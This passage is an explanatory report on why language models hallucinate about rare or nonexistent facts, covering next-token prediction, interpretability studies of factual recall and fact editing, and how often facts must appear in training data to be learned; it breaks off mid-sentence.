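# How language models answer questions about rare or absent facts

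## What happens when a model is asked for a fact

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them much like encyclopedias and search engines, to look up facts such as the author of a book, the date of a treaty or the birthplace of a minor composer. The models usually answer correctly when the fact is famous. When it is obscure, the same model may give the right answer, give a wrong one in equally confident prose, or decline to answer. The outcome depends on what the network retained from training and whether the question elicits it.

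Most facts are rare in the web text that language models learn from. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this text as roughly following a power law, in which a small fraction of facts turn up very often and the majority seldom. The long tail is the very large number of facts and entities that each appear only a few times in the training text. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for how rare a fact must be to count. The survey also includes niche expertise, small languages and thinly digitised history in the long tail, but the narrower definition, based on frequency alone, matters most here.

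### From question to answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the preceding text, called the context. In its example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the software draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, but a rare surname may take several.

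The network computes these probabilities with its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Whatever the model retains about a person exists only as the effect of its weights on the next prediction, not in a separate list of people or table of birthplaces.

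Jurafsky and Martin follow the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through a chat assistant. The software puts the developer's standing instructions before the question, splits the combined text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes each vector in turn, drawing on the other tokens in the context. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Researchers look in the hidden states at particular layers for a stored fact on its way to the output.

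After the last layer, the network turns the final hidden state into a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the Darwin question, the model should assign "Charles" a high probability. The software appends that word to the text and runs the model again, which yields "Darwin". Generation stops when the model produces a special end marker.

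The weights come from two phases of training. In pretraining, the network predicts each token of real text in turn, and after each error an algorithm shifts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In one example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that people or automatic checks prefer. Post-training changes the weights, but the model still produces an answer one token at a time from a probability distribution.

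### Why a model has no "not found"

For comparison, a database of general knowledge stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) gives the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). To find the birthplace, a user sends the query (Dante, born-in, X), and the database looks for a matching triple. If there is none, it returns an empty result.

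Petroni and colleagues put the same query to a language model by writing it as a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and checking how highly the model ranked the right word. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) makes the same comparison using Barack Obama's birthplace and points out that the prompt, unlike the database query, comes with no guarantee of correctness or even success.

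The softmax formula shows why a language model has no equivalent of the empty result. Every $e^{z_i}$ is greater than zero, and the probabilities always add up to one. The network therefore produces a full distribution over next tokens whatever its weights are and whatever name is in the question, even if no one has ever had that name.

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, tried this on GPT-3, then one of the largest models. Given the words "Alan Turing married", it ranked "Sara Lavington" first, with a score of 21%. Turing never married, and Wikidata, the open database that the paper uses for comparison, explicitly records that he had no spouse. For "the first woman on the moon was", GPT-3 offered Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, two astronauts who never went to the moon. These examples don't indicate today's error rates, because GPT-3 is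 obsolete and current assistants have been trained against this sort of error, but the output step that produced them is still in use.

Databases can be incomplete, and an empty result shows only that nobody entered the fact. When Razniewski and colleagues looked up the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Wikidata listed his French citizenship but not his American one. Still, unlike the user of a model, the user of a database can see that a field is empty and can list everything the database contains.

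A model can of course output "I don't know". Those words are text like any other, though, and they appear only if training has made them more probable at that point than a specific answer. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$$

When a model is asked where someone was born, "I don't know" is one sequence of words competing with "He was born in Oslo", "He was born in Bergen" and thousands of others. Pretraining probably does little to make "I don't know" more likely, because people who write a biographical note usually know the birthplace, and people who don't know it rarely publish a page to say so. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that training always requires a model to guess the next word, so the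 hard part is getting it not to make things up. The company also says its Claude models decline questions because of later training to prevent this.

Later training can also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two responses to the question "What is malaria?" from a dataset of human preferences. The preferred response quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is plainly right for malaria, but a model that learned from many such pairs, and from few where admitting ignorance was the better reply, could give "I don't know" a low probability even when it doesn't know the answer.

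Declining to give a specific answer is called abstention, and models don't always abstain when invited to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The scatter suggests that no single date had much probability, but a user who asked once would have seen only one definite date.

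Kalai and colleagues attribute a model's errors to fitting it to the distribution of text, though a particular architecture can add errors of its own. They think word-by-word generation explains less than it seems to, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. It does limit how a reply can continue. Once a reply has begun with "He was born in", hardly anything but a place or a year can follow, and the model has mostly lost the chance to abstain.

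### Four situations behind one question

Halvard Quenby, a botanist, and every detail about him are invented for this example. Someone asks an assistant, with web search switched off, where Halvard Quenby was born. It replies, "Halvard Quenby was born in Bergen, Norway." At least four different situations could have produced that answer.

- *The fact is recalled.* Quenby was born in Bergen, a number of pages in the training text mention it, and the question brings out what the weights hold.
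- *The fact is encoded but not reached.* Quenby was born in Stavanger. The training text included an obituary with that detail, and the model would correctly complete the obituary's own sentence. The bare question does not bring it out, and "Bergen" appears instead.
- *The fact is real but the model never learned it.* Quenby was born in Stavanger, but the only record is a parish register that nobody has digitised, or the training text mentioned it too seldom to leave a usable trace.
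- *The person does not exist.* The user has misremembered a name, or made one up to see what would happen.

Recall here means producing a fact from the model's weights, as opposed to search, which means looking it up in outside documents. A fact is encoded if the weights hold it. The usual evidence for this is that the model can complete the fact in a context like the one it was trained on, whether or not it can answer a direct question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes facts missing from the weights as empty shelves and facts that are present but out of reach as lost keys. In the paper's example, a model may fail to produce "Oasis" when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played.

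A test that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't distinguish facts the model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, whereas better post-training, or generating some intermediate reasoning before answering, may help the model recall a stored one. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures were common even in the strongest models they tested. Their method doesn't cover the invented botanist, because they drew all their facts from Wikipedia.

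When recall fails, "Bergen" is most likely a pattern-based guess, an answer based on what usually holds for similar subjects rather than on the specific fact. The subject's name looks Norwegian, and Bergen is a large Norwegian city with a university. Such a guess can be right: if the undigitised register had said Bergen, the answer would have been true and graded as correct, even though the model had never learned the fact.

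Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, and they note that the word is also commonly used for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A correct guess of "Bergen" as Quenby's birthplace is a hallucination only in the second sense. This report covers both senses by using the word for a specific claim, presented as fact, that is false or has no support. If Quenby does not exist, any birthplace the model gives is a hallucination in both senses, and the only good replies are to abstain or to question the premise.

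Assistants sometimes decline to answer when they don't know a fact. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. A name the model has no information about may belong to nobody, or to a real person whom the training text never mentioned, and without outside documents the model has little basis for telling which. It can properly say only that it has no information, because saying that the person doesn't exist would be a guess.

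The wording of a reply may not show that the model lacks a fact or failed to retrieve it. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of the first author's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year: ChatGPT said Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek said Harvard in 2005, and Llama said MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or year (2001), but each reply could pass for a library catalogue entry. An outsider also cannot tell from these replies whether the correct title was missing from the weights or was stored there but not retrieved.

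The model's probabilities, which the chat window does not show, carry some information about the difference. How much they carry depends partly on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration is a property of many answers, and a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model gives "Bergen" a probability of 12% and no other town a higher one, and answers at this level are right 12% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on these answers, but a system that prints the top answer as a flat statement will be wrong 88% of the time.

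A model can give an answer a high probability without recalling a fact. When Razniewski and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for awards that Alan Turing had won, its most confident completion was the Turing Award, which is named after him but which he never received. The two names occur together so often that the association alone was enough to produce this answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a system such as ChatGPT from the model inside it. In a system with web search, the model can request a search, and the system adds the results to the model's context, so the answer may appear there explicitly. The model still writes its reply by next-token prediction, so it can misread the results, and it can still guess if the search finds nothing about Halvard Quenby.

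## How a stored fact is recalled inside the network

A model that can recall the fact triple (Beats Music, owner, Apple) gives "Apple" the highest probability as the next token after "Beats Music is owned by". Researchers study how the model gets from the prompt to this prediction by damaging or replacing part of its computation and measuring how the probability of "Apple" changes.

Current language models are mostly transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: it updates each token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. It consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.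 For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output,

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network first has a whole name at the name's last token. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and the network can combine all four only at "nea". But the network produces the answer at the prompt's last token, which holds no information about the named subject until attention moves it there.

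### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights). For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it answered correctly.

In this account, the early MLPs first enrich the subject by adding information associated with Beats Music to the hidden state of "Music". To inspect such a state, the researchers applied the model's output step to it, as if it came from the final layer, and read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the pianist and composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "piano", "composition" and "manuscript". The researchers then measured what share of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving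 out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the average of the name's input vectors, before any layer had run, it was 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J. Setting the output of GPT-2's early MLPs to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure counts any word that tends to occur near the name, so a high share doesn't mean that the hidden state holds true facts.

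Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final token. The researchers showed this by blocking attention from the final token to earlier ones, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject, whichever came first in the sentence.

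Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer, "Apple", from the enriched state of "Music" and adds it to the state of the final token. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update, taken alone, had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The right token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was not just copying an answer that already stood out. Enrichment also mattered, since extraction succeeded up to 50% less often when the researchers gave attention the subject's state from an early layer.

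*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four models, changing the relation changed which heads drew on the subject's last token. It also found that the heads most sensitive to the relation helped cause the correct prediction. Some heads may also store part of the fact. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights mapped the subject to the answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which several such mechanisms add up to produce the answer, so the three steps are probably the main route but not the only one.

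### What restoring a layer shows

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that the subject's last token is important. Its method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

- In the *clean run*, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
- In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
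- In the *restored run*, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state with its saved clean value.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the amount of probability it brings back for the correct object $o$:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Hidden states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the network computes its prediction there.

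A restored state could have an effect because it already contains the answer, or because later layers use it to find the answer. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored a state while keeping that token's MLPs frozen at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. The lowest layers therefore appear to hold something closer to the subject's identity, which the middle MLPs turn into information about the subject.

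If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state carries useful information. But blocking the same state removes the answer only if the rest of the network can't make up for the loss. When the network has another route to the same fact, blocking the state may leave the answer intact.

Such alternative routes appear to be common. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still predicted "German" rather than "English", the skipped layers weren't necessary. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts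 needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough, usually deeper and longer, so it is misleading to speak of a single layer that stores a fact.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The enrichment step raises the question of how an MLP can turn a name into facts about its bearer. An influential answer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Without its bias terms, the layer computes

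$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row $k_i$ of $K$ acts as a key, and the corresponding row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value. The better the hidden state matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. The layer also responds to partial matches and blends the results, unlike a database lookup.

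The researchers examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 sampled keys, and found a recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and those in the upper layers to topics, such as television shows. These patterns are much broader than a single fact. A typical input also activated 10–50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. So a fact such as Apple's ownership of Beats Music is probably spread over many pairs.

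Meng and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a memory in which $Wk \approx v$ for every stored pair. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took the average activation at the subject's last token as the key $k_*$, and searched for a value $v_*$ that made the model predict "Paris". They then stored the new pair by changing the matrix to

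$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the update can disturb other memories as little as possible. The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the gap between the desired output and the old output.

In GPT-2 XL, after such edits, the new object was more probable than the old one for essentially all of the edited sentences and for 96.4% of their paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to the location that causal tracing had identified.

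ROME edits work in one direction only. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so each direction needs its own edit. The edited model can also add details that were not part of the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister.

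A successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it may seem, because the layers where edits work best only partly overlap with the layers that tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a stage the computation must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a small construction that shows how a key-value memory could hold complete triples. Every subject, relation and answer has a vector at right angles to all the others, and the function $f$ is squaring. Suppose that Jack was born in Boston, Alice in New York and Bob in Chicago. The key for Jack's birthplace is the sum of the vectors for "Jack" and "born in", and its value is the vector for "Boston". The query "Jack, born in" matches both parts of this key,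 so their dot product is 2 and the weight after squaring is 4. Keys that match only "Jack" or only "born in" get a weight of 1. After the layer adds up the weighted values, Boston scores 4 and no other city scores more than 2.

This version needs three rows for every combination of subject and answer. Smaller designs exist, but their size still grows almost in proportion to the number of facts.

### Facts stored in the geometry of embeddings

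Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a different account, in which the vector for a subject, called its embedding, already contains all of that subject's attributes added together. In this account, the MLP doesn't store facts about individuals and only picks out the attribute that the relation specifies.

They prove that this can work in a simplified setting. There are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects with answers at random, one answer each, from a pool that all relations share. Random pairings leave no regularities to exploit, so the model has to memorise every fact. The proof gives a one-layer transformer that answers all $N \times R$ questions correctly with an embedding of length

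$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. Doubling the number of subjects therefore lengthens each embedding by a fixed amount. But every subject still needs its own embedding, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a key-value memory. The facts have moved from the MLP to the table of embeddings.

Training produced solutions of this kind. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, one-layer models learned every fact once their embeddings had at least 128 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the network, learning 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions.

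To test transfer, the researchers then froze a trained model and drew a new set of random facts. They had already estimated from the old embeddings how the model encoded the answer for each relation, and they used this estimate to calculate new embeddings that encoded the new answers. With these embeddings, the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on facts it had never been trained on, whereas an MLP that had memorised the old pairings would have failed. However, the test does not show that a model can answer without storing the fact, because the researchers had written each answer into the subject's embedding.

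The opposite arrangement can also work, with the MLP holding the facts and the rest of the network being generic. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), small transformers used MLPs built to store facts such as who wrote a book. Replacing one of these MLPs with another that stored different facts raised the prediction error on ordinary words by only about 3%.

It is unclear which arrangement large models use. Ravfogel and colleagues trained simple probes on five open models and found that the probes could often read a subject's attributes directly from the hidden state of its last token. When the subjects were people, the probes scored 0.44 on the input vectors and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means that the right token always ranks first. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that in deep networks much of the geometric structure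 builds up over the layers, as expected if there is an enrichment step. The two accounts may be partly compatible, with early MLPs looking up a subject's attributes and later layers selecting among them.

The geometric account also predicts the errors models make when their embeddings are too small. In models with 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of the wrong answers belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. An equivalent error would be giving the city where someone worked when asked for their birthplace.

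### Differences between model families

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and small by current standards, and newer models may work differently. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models of up to 14 billion weights, testing each on 100 facts it had answered correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLPs at the subject's last token recovered the most probability for the correct answer. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention had the larger effect.

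Their other tests complicate this result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting the most influential MLP layers out of the path removed 84% of the restored effect, while cutting the most influential attention layers removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues argue that this method understates attention's role, because information can travel around a cut attention layer by other paths. They therefore zeroed the output of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, zeroing the early attention layers sharply reduced the share of subject-related words among the model's top tokens. However, this measure is looser than the probability of the correct answer, and the first test suggests that Qwen's early MLPs are important too.

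The pattern can also differ within a model family. In the zeroing test, LLaMA-3.2-3B relied mainly on early attention, while a larger LLaMA model relied on early MLPs. The researchers checked whether the split came from names that span several tokens, but it remained when they used only one-token names. MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size didn't explain it either.

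A later comparison, Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found a smaller difference. It traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In all four, the main site of recall was the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen and the diffusion model derived from it, early attention also contributed, but less. Together the two studies suggest that Qwen models use attention more than GPT models do but still use the MLPs.

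Attention alone can in principle recall stored facts. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model with no MLP can recall facts perfectly in a simplified setting, using one head to handle the relation and another to rule out attributes that don't belong to the subject.

### A trace of this particular subject

These accounts differ on which weights hold a fact, but in all of them recall needs something specific to the subject. In a key-value memory, some combination of keys has to respond to Beats Music and not to music companies in general. In the geometric account, the vector for Beats Music must already encode Apple. Where attention stores the fact, a head's weights must link Beats Music to Apple. The network uses the same mechanism to handle "is owned by" for thousands of companies, and that mechanism can work perfectly even when the weights hold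 nothing about the company in question.

We can work out what happens then from Huang and colleagues' construction. Suppose the query is "Halvard Quenby, born in", and the memory has no key for Quenby, the botanist invented earlier. The "born in" half still matches one key for each person whose birthplace is stored, so Boston, New York and Chicago score 1 each. The layer produces an output, but it doesn't favour any one city.

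In a real model the scores would rarely tie. Far more people are born in some cities than in others, and the tokens of "Halvard Quenby" also occur in other people's names, so the hidden state would partly match keys that training formed for those people. The experiments on real models described here mostly used facts that the model already answered correctly, so they provide much less evidence about how it chooses an answer for a name like this one.

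## How often a fact must appear before it is learned

A model can recall facts about Halvard Quenby only if its training text mentions him. If a fact makes up a share $p$ of the training text, its expected effect on the weights from each batch of text is proportional to $p$. Badhe and colleagues describe the consequence as gradient dilution, in which a common fact repeatedly moves the weights the same way, while a rare one seldom moves them and the updates in between can overwrite its effect. A model also lowers its average error much more by learning which towns usually follow "was born in" than by learning one botanist's birthplace.

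### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared a model's answers with the number of training documents from which it could have learned them. They took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

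A plain text search would mix up different things that share a name and miss alternative names, so the researchers used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. It took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The researchers then read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained related information. So out of every ten documents counted, probably three or four state the fact.

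The main models were BLOOM, with up to 176 billion weights, and the GPT-Neo family, with up to 20 billion. The training text for both was public. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The number of mentions of the subject alone, or of the answer alone, also correlated with accuracy overall. But among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, these counts no longer predicted accuracy. To learn a fact, a model apparently needs training documents that contain both the subject and the answer.

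Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. To test whether relevant documents cause recall, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. On questions that had only ever had a few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. This is good evidence that relevant documents cause recall, but it comes mostly from the common facts. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably accounts for some of its drop in accuracy.

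### Popularity and model size

Outsiders can't count documents when a developer keeps its training text private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They sampled fact triples of 16 kinds from Wikidata and turned them into PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They then tested ten models, ranging from OPT and GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion weights to two versions of GPT-3.

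GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, the one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the GPT-3 version davinci-003 scored 19%. If davinci-003 had the roughly 175 billion weights of the original GPT-3, a thirtyfold increase in size raised the score by four percentage points. Larger models improved mostly on questions about subjects with more than about 10,000 page views a month.

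Even 15% probably overstates what the models recalled. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model can often guess someone's nationality from the name, or answer "red" to a question about colour. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and hardly depended on popularity. It rose steadily with popularity on questions about a film's director, which are much harder to guess. Popularity was measured by page views, which reflect what people read now and are only loosely related to what a model saw in training.

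All the models in these two studies are obsolete, so the percentages no longer apply to current models. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that the largest models of their day had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, a small fraction of what Llama 3.1 405B was later trained on. The slope of the curves is more likely to have lasted, because later experiments on training suggest a reason for it.

### Gains and losses during training

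Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned individual facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion weights, and resumed pretraining on its usual text. They added passages to some batches that GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, so the facts could not have been in the earlier training data. One of the 120 passages described the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister named Zorgon. In some runs each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased, and in others it appeared once. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the correct final phrase in each test sentence.

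The log-probability jumped shortly after each encounter, then fell as training continued on other text. Some of the gain usually remained by the next encounter, so the gains built up.

A model can learn from each mention of a fact without changing its answer. As an invented example, suppose that "Stavanger" starts with a probability of 0.1% as Quenby's birthplace, and that each mention adds 0.5 to its natural log-probability after forgetting. Each mention then multiplies the probability by about 1.65, so five mentions raise it to 1.2% and ten to about 15%. If "Bergen" has a probability of 12% on general grounds, the model keeps answering "Bergen" through the first nine mentions.

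To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues tracked the share $R$ of the accumulated gain that was left after $t$ further steps. It followed

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

where a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. The loss depends on the ratio of the two times, so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For the 7-billion-weight model midway through pretraining, $a$ was 0.25 on the original sentences when the passages repeated word for word, and 0.21 when the wording changed.

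The larger OLMo model gained more from each encounter with a fact than the smaller one. But a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one pretrained on 170 billion. This suggests that extra text helps mainly by mentioning more facts, and mentioning them more often, rather than by increasing how much the model learns from each mention.

The researchers infer that there may be a "learnability threshold", a gap between two mentions long enough for the gain from the first to vanish completely. With gaps that long, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. A fact with ten mentions spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens comes up once every 1.5 trillion tokens, as much text as the most trained OLMo version had seen. It is uncertain whether such a fact lies beyond the threshold, because the estimate comes from extending a fitted line to zero and the experiment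 measured probabilities, not the answers a model would give. The threshold also depends on the training setup, and became dozens of times shorter when the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128.

### From general patterns to individuals

OLMo could already recall facts when these experiments began. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch, most of them with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. They tested the models on sentences about these people that were not in the training data, to separate knowledge of a person from memory of a sentence.

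The model learned in three phases. It first learned which values are common for each attribute, and did as well as an ideal model with no knowledge of any individual. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, such a model would give each a probability of 0.5%. Performance then hardly changed during a plateau whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to link particular people to their own attributes only after this plateau.

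During the plateau, the network was forming the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer. The researchers showed this by training a new model with attention patterns taken from different stages of an earlier model's training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, because they attended to words such as "born in" and gave little weight to the name. In this set-up, the final model did not retain what it saw before the end of the plateau, so mentions of a fact that come too early may not help the model learn it. It isn't clear how far this applies to a large model trained on ordinary text.

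Uneven data helps a model learn about rare people at first, then slows it down. When some people appear much more often than others, the model gets through the plateau faster, and the recall circuit it builds also works for everyone else. But afterwards it learns about rare people more slowly because it seldom sees them. Zucchet and colleagues varied the unevenness with an exponent from 0, where everyone appears equally often, to 1, where frequency falls steeply according to Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest at exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. They got even better results by training the model first on a small group of people and then on the whole population, with everyone appearing equally often.

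At the start of the third phase, as the model learned about individuals, it also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Its confidence was still lower for these people than for those it had seen.

Teaching a model about rare people after training is also difficult. When the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on new individuals, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the associations stored in the MLPs.

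### Capacity in bits per weight

A network could also fail to learn a rare fact because it has no capacity left to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits of knowledge by training GPT-2-style models of many sizes on invented biographies. Picking out one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss takes one bit and a birth date takes many more.

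Their biographies drew on 67,200 possible birth dates (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers. The facts about one person therefore come to

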